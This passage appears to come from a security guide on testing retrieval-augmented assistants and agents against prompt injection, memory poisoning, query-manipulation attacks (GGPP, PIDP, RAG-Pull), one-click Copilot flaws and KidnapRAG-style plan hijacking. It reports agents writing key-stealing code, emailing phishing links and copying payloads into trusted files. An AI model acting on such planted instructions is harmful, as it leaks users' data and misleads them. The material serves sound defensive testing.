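| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved rules for agents, but once such a rule was in memory, the model acted on it in most related tasks. A model that resists saving a record may therefore still act on one that enters memory another way. The surrounding software also affects what a model saves. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

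The retriever returned the false memories for 90% to 98% of related queries but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Over the whole sequence of saving, retrieval and use, related queries led to the attacker's result in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of agent tasks, depending on the model. For unrelated queries, the rate was at most 5%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers had chosen these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results confirm that the attack works on real products but don't give its general success rate.

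At the hospital, a referral letter could plant a false record in the assistant's memory when a doctor asks for a summary of the letter. Because the memory is shared, the record could affect everyone's later sessions, whereas separate memories would limit it to that doctor's. The attacker would not need a portal login.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows planted text through longer sequences of tasks. The attacker adds instructions to a single tool result, and the agent then continues with up to dozens of ordinary tasks. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Rewording the instructions to suit each system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

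Their benchmark separates two reasons planted text can keep reappearing. The original record may remain in memory, or the agent may create new ones. An agent that forwards one invoice because of a planted instruction may record doing so, which gives later sessions a second example to follow. Deleting the original record would then not be enough. A tester should search the memory right after the attack and again after several ordinary tasks, looking for reworded or partial copies as well as exact ones.

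### Payloads that remain after the model refuses them

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, found it harder to get a document to change an agent's memory than *Hidden in Memory* did. They studied Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that read standing instructions and notes from files in the user's workspace. In early attempts, outside content did not easily make the agents rewrite these files, perhaps because the agents treat the files as more privileged than other text. They give no success rate for those attempts. The results may differ because of the type of memory, since saving a fact about a user is routine for a chat assistant and editing a file of standing instructions is not.

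For the main experiments, the researchers put the payloads into the files directly. The results therefore show what happens once an attacker's payload is already there, for example because a user copied a configuration file from a public website. One payload was an instruction to include code in every new Python file to read and print the user's private login key, supposedly for a license audit. The researchers gave the agent a programming task, an unrelated task, and then another programming task, and repeated this sequence ten times for each model.

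| Model | Followed the payload in the first task | Followed it in the last task | Payload still in the file at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Opus 4.7 refused every time but never removed the payload. When the payload was instead a rule to recommend a certain credit card, the model identified it as a likely injection and offered to delete it. Asking is reasonable, because an agent that deletes its user's instructions without permission could also do damage. But if the user doesn't answer, the payload stays where a weaker model can read it. Gadgil and colleagues point out that a user near a usage limit may switch to a cheaper model partway through a session.

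Haiku 4.5 became more likely to comply over time. In the first task, it often wrote the key-reading code into a new file. In the last task, it found that code in the project and apparently treated it as an established convention. In these repeated trials, GPT-5.2 never carried out a third payload, an instruction to install a software package with known security flaws. But in at least one case, it copied the instruction into the workspace's most trusted file and told the user to install the package.

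Each setting had ten trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is clear enough to affect how a tester should record results. A refusal describes the model's behavior in one session, so the tester also needs to check whether the payload is still in memory, whether the agent has copied it elsewhere, and whether the weakest model with access to that memory would follow it.

### How common shared memory is

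The document attacks work on a memory that only one person uses. An attacker who can only send queries relies almost entirely on other people's sessions retrieving records from the same memory bank, and there is little evidence of how many deployed products share memory between users in this way.

Dong and colleagues say shared memory is common. They cite several agent frameworks and a ChatGPT setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which they say lets users share saved memories. The setting's name suggests that users contribute data to improve the model. That is different from retrieving one user's memories in another's session, so the example doesn't show that ChatGPT has a shared memory bank. Pulipaka and colleagues describe consumer assistants' memory as a store of facts about the individual user.

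Shared memory is more plausible in an agent that serves a team. *SMSR* (2026) describes MINJA as exploiting a memory store that serves several users or customers. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that in many deployments one agent serves a whole team or organization, though they don't give a count. One of them also worked on MINJA, so their paper is not fully independent support for the assumption that users share memory.

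The clearest evidence about a particular product concerns OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a warning in OpenClaw's documentation that people who send the assistant direct messages may share one main session unless the operator sets up stronger isolation. An operator could therefore create a shared memory unintentionally. In the paper's example, a student tells a laboratory's shared agent about a medical appointment, and this private detail may affect the answer when another student asks who is free that afternoon.

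Some researchers propose letting an agent use what it learned from one person to help another. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the prompts labeled other users' preferences and told the agent not to apply them to the current user. This didn't always prevent misuse. An audit of 1,743 failed tasks in which a DeepSeek model had seen such preferences confirmed 85 cases, or 4.9%.

*No Attacker Needed* shows that a shared memory can cause errors even if every user is honest. In one example, a user of a hospital database agent explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition and later applies it to a colleague's query that meant the previous calendar year. The colleague gets a wrong patient count with no indication of why.

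The researchers wrote conventions like this by hand and paired each with related questions that the agent had answered correctly without the convention. With GPT-4o, the conventions changed 59.6% of the later answers on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% in a simulated Slack workspace, where the users shared a conversation history instead of a memory bank. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose conventions likely to cause errors, so the rates don't measure how often such errors happen in normal use.

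A tester can use the same method to check for shared memory. The tester asks a question from one account, then asks it from a second account with an unusual but harmless convention, such as rounding all costs to the nearest hundred. A third account then asks the original question. If its answer is rounded, and repeated trials without the convention never produce rounding, one user's query can affect another user's answers. If the answer doesn't change, the accounts may have separate memories, or the retriever may not have retrieved the record this time. To tell which, the tester has to check the memory settings and the list of records the agent retrieved.

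## Checking queries that an attacker writes and a victim submits

An attacker can write all or part of a query that the victim then submits, so the query runs in the victim's own session with the victim's access to files, memory and tools. Giving each user a separate memory stops one person's records from reaching another's session, but it doesn't prevent this attack. The attacker doesn't need an account, and in the simplest cases nothing has to be in the store beforehand. The attacker's instructions don't have to rank in the top k either, because the application treats them as the user's own request. Controls that apply only to retrieved text therefore miss them.

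An attacker's words can reach a victim's query in several ways. A link to an assistant can contain a prompt that fills the input box when the page opens. A user may copy a prompt from a website, or use a template from a service that promises better prompts. Software between the user and the assistant, such as a browser plug-in or a proxy server, can add words after the user presses Enter.

### Moving the query towards a chosen passage

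Some added words target the retriever instead of the model. GGPP, the attack mentioned earlier, adds computed tokens to a known question. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed it to push the correct passage out of the results and bring in one the attacker chose, as they describe in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*. The attacker doesn't need to plant text because the chosen passage is already in the store. At the hospital, that passage could be an outdated guideline.

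The attacker has to know the question, the correct passage and the chosen passage, but not the rest of the store. The attacker also needs white-box access to the embedding model, because GGPP uses gradients to find tokens that reduce

L(a) = 1 − sim(E(a + q), E(t)) + λ × sim(E(a + q), E(c))

Here a is the added prefix, q the question, t the chosen passage and c the correct one. The weight λ, normally 1, sets how strongly the attack pushes the query away from the correct passage. In the earlier example, the nurse's question had a similarity of 0.60 to the visiting hours and 0.80 to the discharge summary. If the attacker wants the visiting hours retrieved, L starts at 1 − 0.60 + 0.80, or 1.20. Once added words have moved the query to (3, 4), the two similarities swap and L falls to 0.80.

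A random starting prefix usually fails, so GGPP begins with words from the chosen passage. It masks the passage's tokens one at a time, measures how far each change moves the passage's embedding, and builds the first prefix from the tokens that move it most.

Hu and colleagues tested prefixes of five or ten tokens on four collections of 1,000 entries each, using questions for which the retriever had originally found the correct passage. The chosen passage reached the top ten for 19.8% to 88.6% of the questions, depending on the collection and the embedding model. The highest figure came from GPT-J-6B, a general language model, on a collection where it had found the correct passage for only 51.5% of questions before the attack. With the one dedicated embedding model tested, which is a better guide to real applications, the rate was 19.8% to 28.9% on three collections and 71.6% on the fourth.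 In a larger store, the chosen passage would also compete with more entries.

Hu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognize altered questions from the activity in the embedding model's last layer. It scored between 86.4% and 100%, where 50% is chance. However, they trained and tested it on prefixes from the same attack, so it might miss prefixes made another way. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with a closed embedding service.

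### Adding a suffix to any question

GGPP computes a new prefix for each question. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the same suffix to whatever the victim asks, so that the system answers a question chosen by the attacker. The attacker first plants passages that begin with the chosen question and support a false answer to it. The suffix repeats that question and contains an instruction to answer it instead of the victim's. This moves the query's embedding towards the planted passages and also redirects the model.

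The attacker must be able to add passages to the store and must control a point on the query's path, such as a compromised plug-in, proxy or piece of server software. The attacker needs no access to the internals of the retriever or the model. This is still a lot to assume, since someone who controls a proxy may also be able to rewrite the answers on their way back, without poisoning the store.

With five planted passages and k = 5, the attack success rate averaged 98.1% across eight models and the three collections used for PoisonedRAG. PoisonedRAG itself averaged 92% in the same tests. (The GGPP figure in this comparison, 82.9%, is for a version with planted passages added, so it says little about the original method.)

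The attack would probably succeed less often in practice. Wang and colleagues used one target question per collection, so their average covers only three questions. The average also leaves out some models on which the attack did worse than PoisonedRAG, and they report that some safety-oriented models refused almost every time. The retriever was Contriever, which other studies found unusually easy to attack, and the prompt had no safeguards separating instructions from retrieved text. They also counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the output, even though it answered a question the victim hadn't asked. A doctor who asked about kidney function and got a dose for an unrelated drug would notice. To deceive the doctor, the attacker would have to choose a question close to the doctor's own, which again requires some idea of what doctors ask.

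The number of planted passages mattered most on MS MARCO, where the success rate rose from about 30% with one passage to over 90% with five. On the other two collections, two passages were enough to push the rate above 95%. Retrieving more passages lowered the success rate in some cases. On MS MARCO, raising k from five to ten cut it from 97% to 82% for one small Qwen model.

Wang and colleagues also tried the suffix without planting anything. They used a looser measure that counted any answer containing either the false answer or a keyword from the attacker's question. The rate ranged from 0% to 98% across three models and three collections. A suffix alone can therefore take an answer off topic, but a tester can't predict how often without trying it on the application's own model.

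### Invisible characters in code search

A user who reads a prompt carefully might notice a strange prefix or suffix. The attack in *RAG-Pull* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) avoids this by using Unicode characters that don't show on screen. The victim is a programmer whose assistant searches a code collection for examples. The attacker can insert the invisible characters into the programmer's question through a website that improves prompts, into malicious code in a public repository, or into both.

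An attacker who alters only the question or only the code needs black-box access to the embedding model. The attacker generates 32 sets of insertions, scores them, combines them and keeps those that score better, for up to three rounds. An attacker who alters both doesn't need to search. Inserting the same invisible character throughout the question and in parts of the code where it won't stop the program from running makes the two embeddings artificially similar.

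The table shows results for two of the three test sets. The planted code in both sets would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

| Test set | What the attacker altered | Retrieved, k = 1 | In the model's code, k = 1 | Retrieved, k = 5 | In the model's code, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Question only | 3.9% | 3.5% | 23.4% | 6.4% |
| Python | Question and code | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 48.8% |
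| Java | Question only | 99.6% | 62.8% | 99.6% | 2.9% |
| Java | Question and code | 100% | 83.7% | 100% | 8.8% |

Altering only the code was much less effective. Across all three test sets, the malicious code reached the top five for at most 17.2% of questions, and the model used it for at most 8%. Altering the question has a larger effect because it also moves the question away from the honest examples.

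In the Java tests, the retriever returned the malicious code almost every time, but the model rarely used it when four benign examples appeared beside it. This happened even though the prompt described all retrieved code as safe and told the model to combine every example. The collections held only 239 to 424 questions, so the malicious code had few other entries to outrank.

In another Java test, the malicious code was a slightly altered, vulnerable version of the correct example. The unaltered question was closer to the correct version in about 80% of cases. After Stambolic and colleagues added invisible characters amounting to 20% of the question's length, it was closer to the vulnerable version in about 80%. An attacker whose passage already fits the question therefore needs to alter the question only slightly.

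The attack works only if the embedding model preserves invisible characters, but many models replace them with a generic "unknown" token. An application can also strip them from queries and documents. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji, so the developer has to choose which to remove.

### "Summarize with AI" links

Companies already use prefilled links to influence assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found at least 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to plant promotional instructions in the assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". A click opened the user's assistant with a prompt to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or favor it in later recommendations. Some prompts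 contained whole passages of advertising copy.

The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons, including website plug-ins, probably helped the practice spread. The practice also works on a memory that only one person uses, so it avoids the main obstacle for attackers who rely on a shared memory bank.

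The figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported in Copilot. The counts also leave out buttons on web pages whose links nobody emailed, because they come from a search of email traffic.

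In a hospital, a drug company's page could include a button that makes the assistant prefer that company's information about its own products. A doctor who clicked it might get slanted answers months later and have no reason to connect them to the click.

### SearchLeak

A link can also make an assistant give away data immediately. *SearchLeak* (2026), published by the security company Varonis on June 15, describes a flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which email filters would be unlikely to block. Copilot ran the prompt in the link as if the victim had typed it, found an email and leaked its subject line through the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Microsoft's safeguard against such images took effect only after Copilot had finished writing the answer, and by then the browser had already requested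 the image.

Unlike EchoLeak's instructions, SearchLeak's didn't have to be retrieved first, because they arrived as the question itself.

The demonstration extracted only an email subject line, though a subject line can reveal a one-time security code. Copilot searches with the user's full permissions, so Varonis says an attacker could reach anything the victim could open, including email text, calendar entries, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The attacker would not have needed to log in.

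Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's public record of the flaw, appeared on June 4. It states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to act, and that no one was known to have exploited it. Microsoft rated the severity as critical, although the numerical score was only 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. An organization that ranks vulnerabilities by score alone could give a flaw like this too low a priority.

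In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another one-click flaw, in the personal version of Copilot. An ordinary link could fill in a prompt, but the user had to press Enter to submit it. Adding an undocumented setting to the link made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded, and it kept running even if the victim closed the tab immediately. The prompt could make Copilot search the victim's connected email, files and calendar. Varonis had reported the flaw in December 2025, saw no sign that anyone had exploited it, and said Microsoft released patches on August 18.

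### What to check

A tester should find out which parts of a query can come from someone other than the user, and whether the user sees those parts before the query runs. The table lists the main cases for the hospital assistant. All the tests use harmless text.

| Where outside words can enter | What the user can see before the query runs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the assistant | The prompt, if the page waits for Enter; nothing, if it runs on loading | Open a link containing an ordinary question and see whether an answer appears without any further action |
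| A copied prompt or template | The visible words, but not invisible characters | Paste a question with invisible characters and check whether they reach the embedding model |
| A browser plug-in | Possibly nothing, if the plug-in acts after the user presses Enter | Compare what the user typed with what the server received |
| A proxy or other software on the query's path | Nothing | Compare what the server received with what the retriever and the model received |

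The tester should compare the queries character by character, because different queries can look identical on screen. Many applications deliberately rewrite queries before searching, so the tester needs a list of expected changes to recognize unexpected ones.

Requiring the user to press Enter is a weak safeguard if the user doesn't read the prompt. The prompts Microsoft found typically began with a reasonable request for a summary, and a small input box might hide the rest. The tester should try a long prompt and see how much of it is visible. The tester should also check whether a prompt from a link can save to memory, open patient records or send email without a separate confirmation.

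Security staff can look for past attempts by searching email and web logs for AI assistant links that contain prompts with words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This would find most of the promotional links that Microsoft describes, but not a SearchLeak-style prompt, which need not mention memory.

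## Testing whether retrieved text can change an agent's plan

In agentic RAG, the model writes most of the search queries and bases each one on what earlier searches returned. Planted text can therefore change what the agent looks for and does next, as well as the answer it gives. A tester who reads only final answers can miss this, because an agent may run several searches on a subject the attacker chose and still end with a harmless reply.

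### Why extra searches both help and hurt

A single planted document often fails against an agent because the agent can compare it with other evidence, set it aside and search again. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked whether two plants were both orchids. The first search returned a planted document denying that the first plant's name was valid. The agent noted the conflict and searched for the second plant, which brought it back to the user's question. A system that searches only once can't do this. In Korn's comparison of designs, agentic RAG roughly halved the success rate of a planted false claim.

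Each search also gives planted text another chance to reach the model. Once retrieved, the text stays in the working memory that Mishra and colleagues describe and can affect later searches, unless the software removes or summarizes old results.

If a planted text has a 10% chance of ranking in the top k for any one search, and an agent makes five searches with independent chances, the probability of retrieving the text at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An agent's searches for one task tend to be similar, so the real figure would usually be lower, though still above 10%.

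### How KidnapRAG works

KidnapRAG is an attack that uses an agent's repeated searches to lead the agent away from the user's question. The attacker can send queries and publish documents where the agent searches, but has no access to the model, the retriever or the system prompt.

In the first stage, the attacker only needs to query the assistant. Many assistants display their search queries and sources while they work, so the attacker submits the target question and records each search that appears. The attacker can then copy the agent's own wording, which removes much of the guesswork from getting text retrieved.

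The attacker then plants three kinds of documents. A bait document begins with one of the observed queries so that it ranks highly. It reinterprets a term in the question and tells the agent to search next for a made-up name. No genuine passage mentions that name, so the attacker's next document has almost no competition in the search results. Link documents assure the agent that it is on the right track and suggest further searches that each retrieve the next document. The final document presents the attacker's answer as the natural conclusion. The attacker has to write new bait for each question but can reuse the other documents.

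Suppose a hospital's patient portal displays the assistant's searches. An attacker asks about the maximum dose of a drug and sees the assistant search for the drug's name together with "kidney function". A doctor's question would probably lead to a similar search. The attacker then gets a referral letter into the store, claiming that the dose now depends on a risk score with an invented name. If the assistant searches for the score, it finds only the attacker's other letters, the last of which gives a false dose. An attacker who can only send queries could watch the searches but would still need a way to get the letters into the store.

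### Results against PoisonedRAG

Choi and colleagues tested two agent frameworks, ReAct and WebThinker, each with two open models. ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching, and WebThinker is designed for models trained to reason at length. For every attack they compared, they planted five documents per observed search query, each starting with that query. The table gives results for the HotpotQA questions.

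| Agent and model | PoisonedRAG's ASR | Best ASR among five earlier attacks | KidnapRAG's ASR | Correct answers before attack | Correct answers under KidnapRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 8% | 30% | 39% | 68% | 20% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 16% | 64% | 75% | 20% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 4% | 4% | 51% | 71% | 35% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9% | 9% | 23% | 68% | 46% |

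On two other sets of multi-step questions, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, KidnapRAG succeeded between 39% and 78% of the time, and PoisonedRAG never exceeded 10%.

These tests put PoisonedRAG at a disadvantage because the attacker's goal was a fixed harmful response unrelated to the question, whereas PoisonedRAG was built to support plausible false answers. Korn's agentic system gave a plausible false answer in 14.9% to 43.8% of cases, so 8% is too low an estimate for an attacker who wants to change a dose. With Qwen2.5, an older attack that combines several ways of overriding the user's request also came fairly close to KidnapRAG.

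The attack success rates (ASR) for KidnapRAG itself are from the number of link stages that worked best with each model. Choi and colleagues tried zero to four stages, and on HotpotQA the ASR ranged from 46% to 64% with Llama and from 19% to 51% with QwQ. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use would have to guess the best number.

The fall in correct answers also matters. With Qwen2.5, at least 41% of outputs under KidnapRAG contained neither the correct answer nor the attacker's, and a tester who counts only the attacker's answer would record all of these as successful resistance.

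### What each document contributes

Choi and colleagues removed one role at a time to find out whether the attack needs all three. They also tried putting all the text into a single document.

| Planted documents | ASR, ReAct with Qwen2.5 | ASR, WebThinker with QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| All three roles | 39% | 51% |
| Without bait | 21% | 9% |
| Without links | 28% | 19% |
| Without the final document | 0% | 0% |
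| Everything in one document | 12% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative because the agent received the same content and mostly ignored it. Spreading the content over several searches made it three to eight times as effective. The links helped less consistently than the bait. On 2WikiMultihopQA with Qwen2.5, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with or without the links. Without the final document, the agent had no attacker's answer to repeat, but the detour alone still reduced correct answers from 68% to 24% with Qwen2.5.

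Hiding the agent's searches from users helps somewhat. When the attacker couldn't see the searches, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 38% with QwQ and stayed at 23% with DeepSeek. On the other two question sets it fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. The hospital could hide the searches from patients and leave them visible to staff, who may need them to check an answer.

Choi and colleagues also tried three defenses on HotpotQA, applying each every time the agent searched. The sandwich defense repeats the task after the retrieved text. Spotlighting marks retrieved text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. RAGDefender tries to filter out planted passages.

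| Agent and model | No defense | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% | 28% | 28% | 47% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 66% | 22% | 40% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% | 18% | 17% | 10% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% | 14% | 20% | 4% |

Only spotlighting reduced the attack success rate for all four models, and it barely helped with DeepSeek. The researchers list checks across several steps among the defenses they did not try. Such a check could compare each new search with the user's original question, which seems better suited to an attack that works by gradual drift.

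In practice, the attack would face obstacles that the experiments left out. It needs many documents, since the researchers planted five baits for each search and five versions of each link document. These documents imitated system messages about recovering from an error, which would look odd among referral letters. On the open web, they would also have to get into a search engine's index and outrank established sites.

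A tester can check for this weakness by adding one harmless document to the store. The document should match a common question and suggest a follow-up search for a nonsense word that appears nowhere else in the store. If the word turns up in the agent's search log, retrieved text has changed its plan, whatever the final answer was.

### Plan injection

KidnapRAG changes an agent's plan by suggesting searches. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who edits the plan directly. Some agents keep a list of steps and return to it after each action. In plan injection, the attacker adds steps to that list. This requires write access to wherever the plan is stored, which might be an unprotected file on the user's device, a third-party cloud service or a compromised browser extension, so the attacker needs more access than someone who can only publish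 documents. The experiments still help test retrieved text because they show what kinds of steps a planner accepts.

Patlan and colleagues distinguish three levels by how well the added steps fit the user's task. In the table, a nurse has asked the hospital assistant to find a pharmacy that stocks a patient's drug.

| Level | Relation to the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contextual | None | Send the patient's address to an outside website |
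| Task-aligned | Same subject | Recommend a particular company for delivering the drug |
| Context-chained | Each step gives a reason for the next | Look for nearby pharmacies, look up the patient's address to find the closest, and enter the address on the attacker's website |

They tested these levels on Agent-E, a web-browsing agent in which one component plans and another operates the browser. The planner used GPT-4o and reviewed its progress after every step. Each category had 15 cases, and they ran each case five times.

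| Attacker's goal | Non-contextual | Task-aligned | Context-chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | 0% | 18.7% | Not tested |
| A chosen opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | Not tested |
| Theft of private data | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |

Task-aligned advertising succeeded in 78.7% of runs.

The planner keeps or drops a step mainly based on whether it serves the user's request. Sending an address to an unknown site doesn't help find a pharmacy, so the planner drops that step. In the chained version, looking up the address does help find the closest pharmacy, and entering it on a website looks like the next part of the same job, so no single step stands out as wrong. Patlan and colleagues compared embeddings for a sample of the tasks and found that the chained steps were close to both the user's task and the attacker's goal, while the unrelated steps were far from the user's task. MINJA's bridging step,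 which gives an agent a plausible reason to switch from one drug to another, relies on the same weakness.

Opinions are easy to steer because the planner has no fact to check them against. The low rate for wrong facts is less reassuring than it seems, because these injections only told the agent to give a wrong answer, without supporting evidence, and the agent could look up the true answer on the web. A forged guideline does supply evidence, and the tests of false claims produced much higher rates.

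In a second test on 45 web tasks, Patlan and colleagues tried to steal a name, birth date and address. A language model wrote each injection to suit what the agent had done so far. They compared Agent-E with Browser-use, which has no separate planner.

| Agent | Non-contextual | Task-aligned | Context-chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-use | 19% | 31% | 63% |
| Agent-E | Not compared here | 20.6% | 46% |

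A planner that checks each step therefore helps, but not enough to stop an attacker who knows the task. These rates are from agents defended by a warning in the system prompt and tags identifying outside content as data. Without these defenses, planted instructions succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether they were in web pages or in the plan. The defenses stopped most of the web-page attacks but did much less against plan injection, probably because the tags cover only outside content and the agent treats the plan as its own work.

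Newer models show the same difference between related and unrelated steps. Pulipaka and colleagues put a hidden goal into the context of six models from 2026 and varied how close it was to the user's request. When the goal was on a different subject, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used it, and the other four models used it in 2% to 6% of responses. When the goal's subject was close to the request, the rate was 42% for GPT-5.4, 54% for GPT-5.5, 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78% to 85% for the other three.

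Recommendations also remain easy to influence. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) tested text that service providers planted to make an assistant favor them. The text made the assistant recommend the provider's choice more often in all 15 combinations of five assistants, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three simulated environments. It also influenced the decisions of the simulated user, played by GPT-5. At the hospital, a question about which of two similar drugs to prescribe would be a more sensitive test than one about a maximum dose.

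Attack methods are moving in the same direction. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes a method that starts with a complete record of an agent doing a task normally, then fits the attacker's steps around it. The method keeps only the attacks that reach their goal while the user's task continues. A test that contains only commands to ignore the user would miss these attacks. The tester should write one harmless extra step in all three of Patlan and colleagues' forms and report a separate rate for each.

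### Harmful actions by one agent and by several

Chang and colleagues tracked planted emails from retrieval to action. They used one Enron employee's mailbox and had a language model write ten questions the employee might often ask, such as a request to summarize how a type of deal gets approved. They planted one email for each question. The agent could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run Python code. They repeated every test five times, so each rate is based on 50 runs.

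The agents often reworded the user's question before searching. This weakened the simplest method of getting the planted email retrieved, which was to copy the expected question into it. In one of the GPT-4o tests, that method got the email into the top five results only 56% of the time. Ten optimized tokens got it there every time. The table shows results for the combined method, which uses both the tokens and the question.

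| What the planted email was meant to cause | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's answer to the question | 16% | 4% |
| An outgoing email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| An outgoing email that also copies the planted instructions | 18% | 64% |
| A phishing link sent to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Malicious code, run by a single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Malicious code, run by a group of agents | 80% | 36% |

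The malicious code copied the user's private login keys to the attacker. A single GPT-4o agent ran it in 2% to 4% of cases, depending on the retrieval method, but almost always emailed the phishing link to every contact. Chang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o responds cautiously to overtly harmful text but readily completes routine email tasks. The phishing result resembles the planner's behavior in the plan-injection tests, since sending messages is an ordinary part of an email assistant's job. Refusing to run suspicious code is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will refuse to misuse its everyday tools.

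The group test used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator divides the work among specialized agents. One agent searched the mailbox, another wrote code and a third ran it. GPT-4o ran the malicious code 72% of the time with the optimized tokens alone and 80% of the time with the combined method.

Chang and colleagues think this may be because each agent sees only part of the task. The agent that runs the code receives it from a teammate and treats it as harmless. It never sees the planted email or the user's question, so it can't notice that the summary the user requested doesn't require login keys.

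This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. For the group test, the researchers also changed the software and reworded the payload, using a template designed for systems with several agents. Some of the jump from 2% to 80% may come from those changes. The increase was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, from 22% to 36%, which the researchers attribute to that model's inconsistency in following instructions.

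Even so, testing a single agent can't replace testing the group, since GPT-4o was the safer of the two models alone but the less safe in the group. If the hospital has one agent read referral letters and another send email, a tester should record exactly what the email agent receives. If it gets only an address and a file to attach, it can't tell a doctor's request from an outsider's.

### Resistance of current models

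The KidnapRAG, plan-injection and Enron experiments all used models released no later than early 2025. Developers have since trained their models to resist injected instructions, and some now publish test results.

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public test in the form of a competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

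Gray Swan built a benchmark from the competition attacks that worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the September results below. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the December results, which come from Gray Swan's own tracker. The attacks may differ between the two dates.

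| Model | Date of results | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | September 2026 | 24–53% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% |
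| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The choice of model now greatly affects the risk of injection. Open models generally did worse in the tracker, so a hospital that runs one on its own servers to protect patients' privacy may be accepting a much higher risk.

Fable 5.1's rate also varied by type of task, from 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen to 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use, the category closest to the hospital assistant. Anthropic reports these rates for the model without its safeguards specific to prompt injection.

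OpenAI uses its own tests, so its figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, indirect attacks, which use planted text, succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts. It also reports that direct attacks by a hostile user succeeded far less often against one of those models, in about 0.05% of attempts. In October, indirect attacks still succeeded against GPT-6 Sol in 2.87% of attempts, based on the robustness score in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

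A low attack success rate can rise when the attacks improve. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark in July, and it scored 4.8% in September, after the benchmark had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. A targeted attack can also succeed far more often than the attacks in a general test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that no injections succeeded in a commissioned test of Claude Code, but that one researcher then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

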